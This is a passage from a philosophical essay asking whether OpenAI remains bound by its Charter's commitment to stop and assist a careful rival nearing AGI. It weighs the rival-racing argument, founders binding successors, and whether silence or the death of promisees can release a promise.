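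Owens also explains why some reasons cannot justify breaking a promise. A promise rules some considerations out of the promisor's deliberations, but not all. The stop-and-assist commitment must rule out lost market share as a reason to break it, because any company that stops competing loses market share. It need not rule out evidence that stopping would cause a disaster.

### Handing the field to worse rivals

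A lab may say it has evidence of this kind, because less careful companies would win if it stopped. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause. OpenAI could add that, according to its Charter, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have enough influence on how AGI affects society.

The argument is weaker against the stop-and-assist commitment than against a lone pause, because the commitment requires OpenAI to step aside only for a careful project, and to help that project. Suppose a careful rival has a 50 per cent chance of building AGI first, OpenAI has 30 per cent and a careless lab has 20 per cent.

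| What OpenAI does | Careful rival wins | OpenAI wins | Careless lab wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Stops, and its chances pass to the others in proportion | About 71% | 0 | About 29% |
| Stops and gives its whole advantage to the careful rival | 80% | 0 | 20% |

If OpenAI stops and assists, the careless lab gains nothing, and the careful rival's larger lead gives it more time for safety work. The argument has some force only if OpenAI cannot assist, perhaps because the law forbids it. Even then, OpenAI would have to weigh nine extra percentage points for the careless lab against the danger of keeping three companies in the race instead of two.

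OpenAI also can't call the existence of careless rivals a change of circumstances, because it made the commitment in the expectation of a race.

If a lab could show that keeping its promise would make a disaster more likely, it should break the promise. It would still owe the public its evidence, as much of what it promised as it could safely deliver, and some effort to create conditions in which it could stop. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report that the company wants somebody to slow everyone down. That is consistent with refusing to stop alone, provided OpenAI really works for a joint slowdown and accepts one when it comes.

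### Founders and their successors

If nobody can release OpenAI from its promise, the few people who wrote its Charter in 2018 seem to have bound everyone who will ever run the company. Even a constitution can usually be amended. A future board, every employee and most of the public might all think the promise foolish, yet none of them could end it.

The burden falls mainly on the promisor, however, and nobody has to build AGI. Liberman discusses Kim Davis, a Kentucky county clerk who had sworn to uphold the law but refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court legalised their marriages in 2015. Liberman argues that Davis could have escaped her oath by resigning, but was not entitled to stay in office and refuse. Similarly, OpenAI leaders who cannot accept the stop-and-assist commitment can give up building AGI.

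To escape its promise, OpenAI would have to give up its role in earnest. Liberman considers a husband who vows always to support his wife and then fails to defend her cooking. The husband cannot say that he has moved to a new role, as a husband who supports her in everything except cooking. Likewise, OpenAI could not escape its promise by declaring that it is now the kind of lab that collaborates with rivals instead of stepping aside for them, or by moving its models to a new company that has promised nothing.

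OpenAI's current leaders also have less reason to complain than their distant successors might, because the company recommitted to the Charter in 2025. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called this "one of the key concessions" the state obtained.

This reply works best for promises to hold back. Stopping still deprives other people of something, such as a new drug that patients are waiting for, but it rarely puts them in danger. A promise to keep doing something can be much more dangerous. If OpenAI's founders had promised to publish all their research forever, their successors might have had to choose between closing the company and publishing instructions for a dangerous system. OpenAI avoided this by warning in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. A lab that had made such a promise without a warning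 would probably have to break it and explain why.

### Silence and long acquiescence

A promisee who stays silent for long enough can sometimes lose the right to complain. Suppose Ruth promises to drive Omar's mother every Friday, then tells Omar that she has stopped. He says nothing for a year, and Ruth sells her car. He can't fairly demand that she drive his mother next Friday, because his silence led her to think he didn't mind. Sidgwick treats what a promisor owes to people whose expectations he raised unintentionally as a matter of justice more than of good faith. Omar may owe Ruth something for a similar reason.

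Humanity's silence has not misled OpenAI in this way, because the company knows how few people have heard of the stop-and-assist commitment. Unlike Ruth, OpenAI has not told anyone that it has stopped. Altman's statement that the company must be "prepared to update our positions as we learn more" is too general to count as notice. And some people who know about the commitment, such as the campaigners, have not been silent.

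Delay in objecting is, by itself, weak evidence of a release even between governments, which have lawyers to object for them. Nauru became independent in 1968 and did not sue Australia over earlier phosphate mining until 1989. Australia argued that Nauru had waited too long, but the International Court of Justice let the case go ahead, partly because Nauru had raised the matter several times in the meantime.

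The promise could still lapse as its promisees die, even if no one releases it. Suppose OpenAI openly withdrew the Charter in 2027. On the standing-offer reading, nobody born after that would have a promissory claim, and by about 2150 nearly everyone who did have one would be dead. Unless promises outlive their promisees, as Feinberg thought they do, OpenAI would then owe the promise to almost nobody. This would probably happen too late to matter for the stop-and-assist commitment, because somebody is likely to have built AGI long before then.
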